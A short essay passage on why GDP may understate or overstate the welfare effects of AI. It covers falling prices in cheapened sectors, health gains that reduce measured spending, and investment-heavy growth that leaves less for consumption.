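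A sector can improve enormously and still shrink as a share of spending, as computing has. Official statisticians adjust for falling prices, but the lower spending gives the sector less weight in future growth. If AI made legal advice so cheap that total spending on it fell by three quarters, a later doubling in the amount of advice would add only about a quarter as much to GDP as it would have before.

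Some improvements reduce measured output at first. If a $1,000 treatment prevented a case of dementia that would have required $100,000 of care, spending would fall by $99,000. GDP would recover only as the family bought other things and the carers found other work. Free services and saved time often don't appear in GDP, so *The Jagged Boom* predicts that daily life will improve more than measured growth implies. Conversable Economist similarly suggests that AI-based health research might matter more for people's well-being than for economic growth. If people lived twice as long in good health but earned and spent the same amount each year, GDP per person wouldn't change.

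GDP can also exaggerate how much better off people are, because it counts a new data centre in the same way as the food and housing they use. If the extreme scenario did require three quarters of output to go into investment, and foreigners didn't pay for it, Americans would have less to consume even as GDP grew faster than ever before. A scenario therefore needs figures for what each sector delivers, such as homes completed, patients cured and cases decided, as well as a growth rate.
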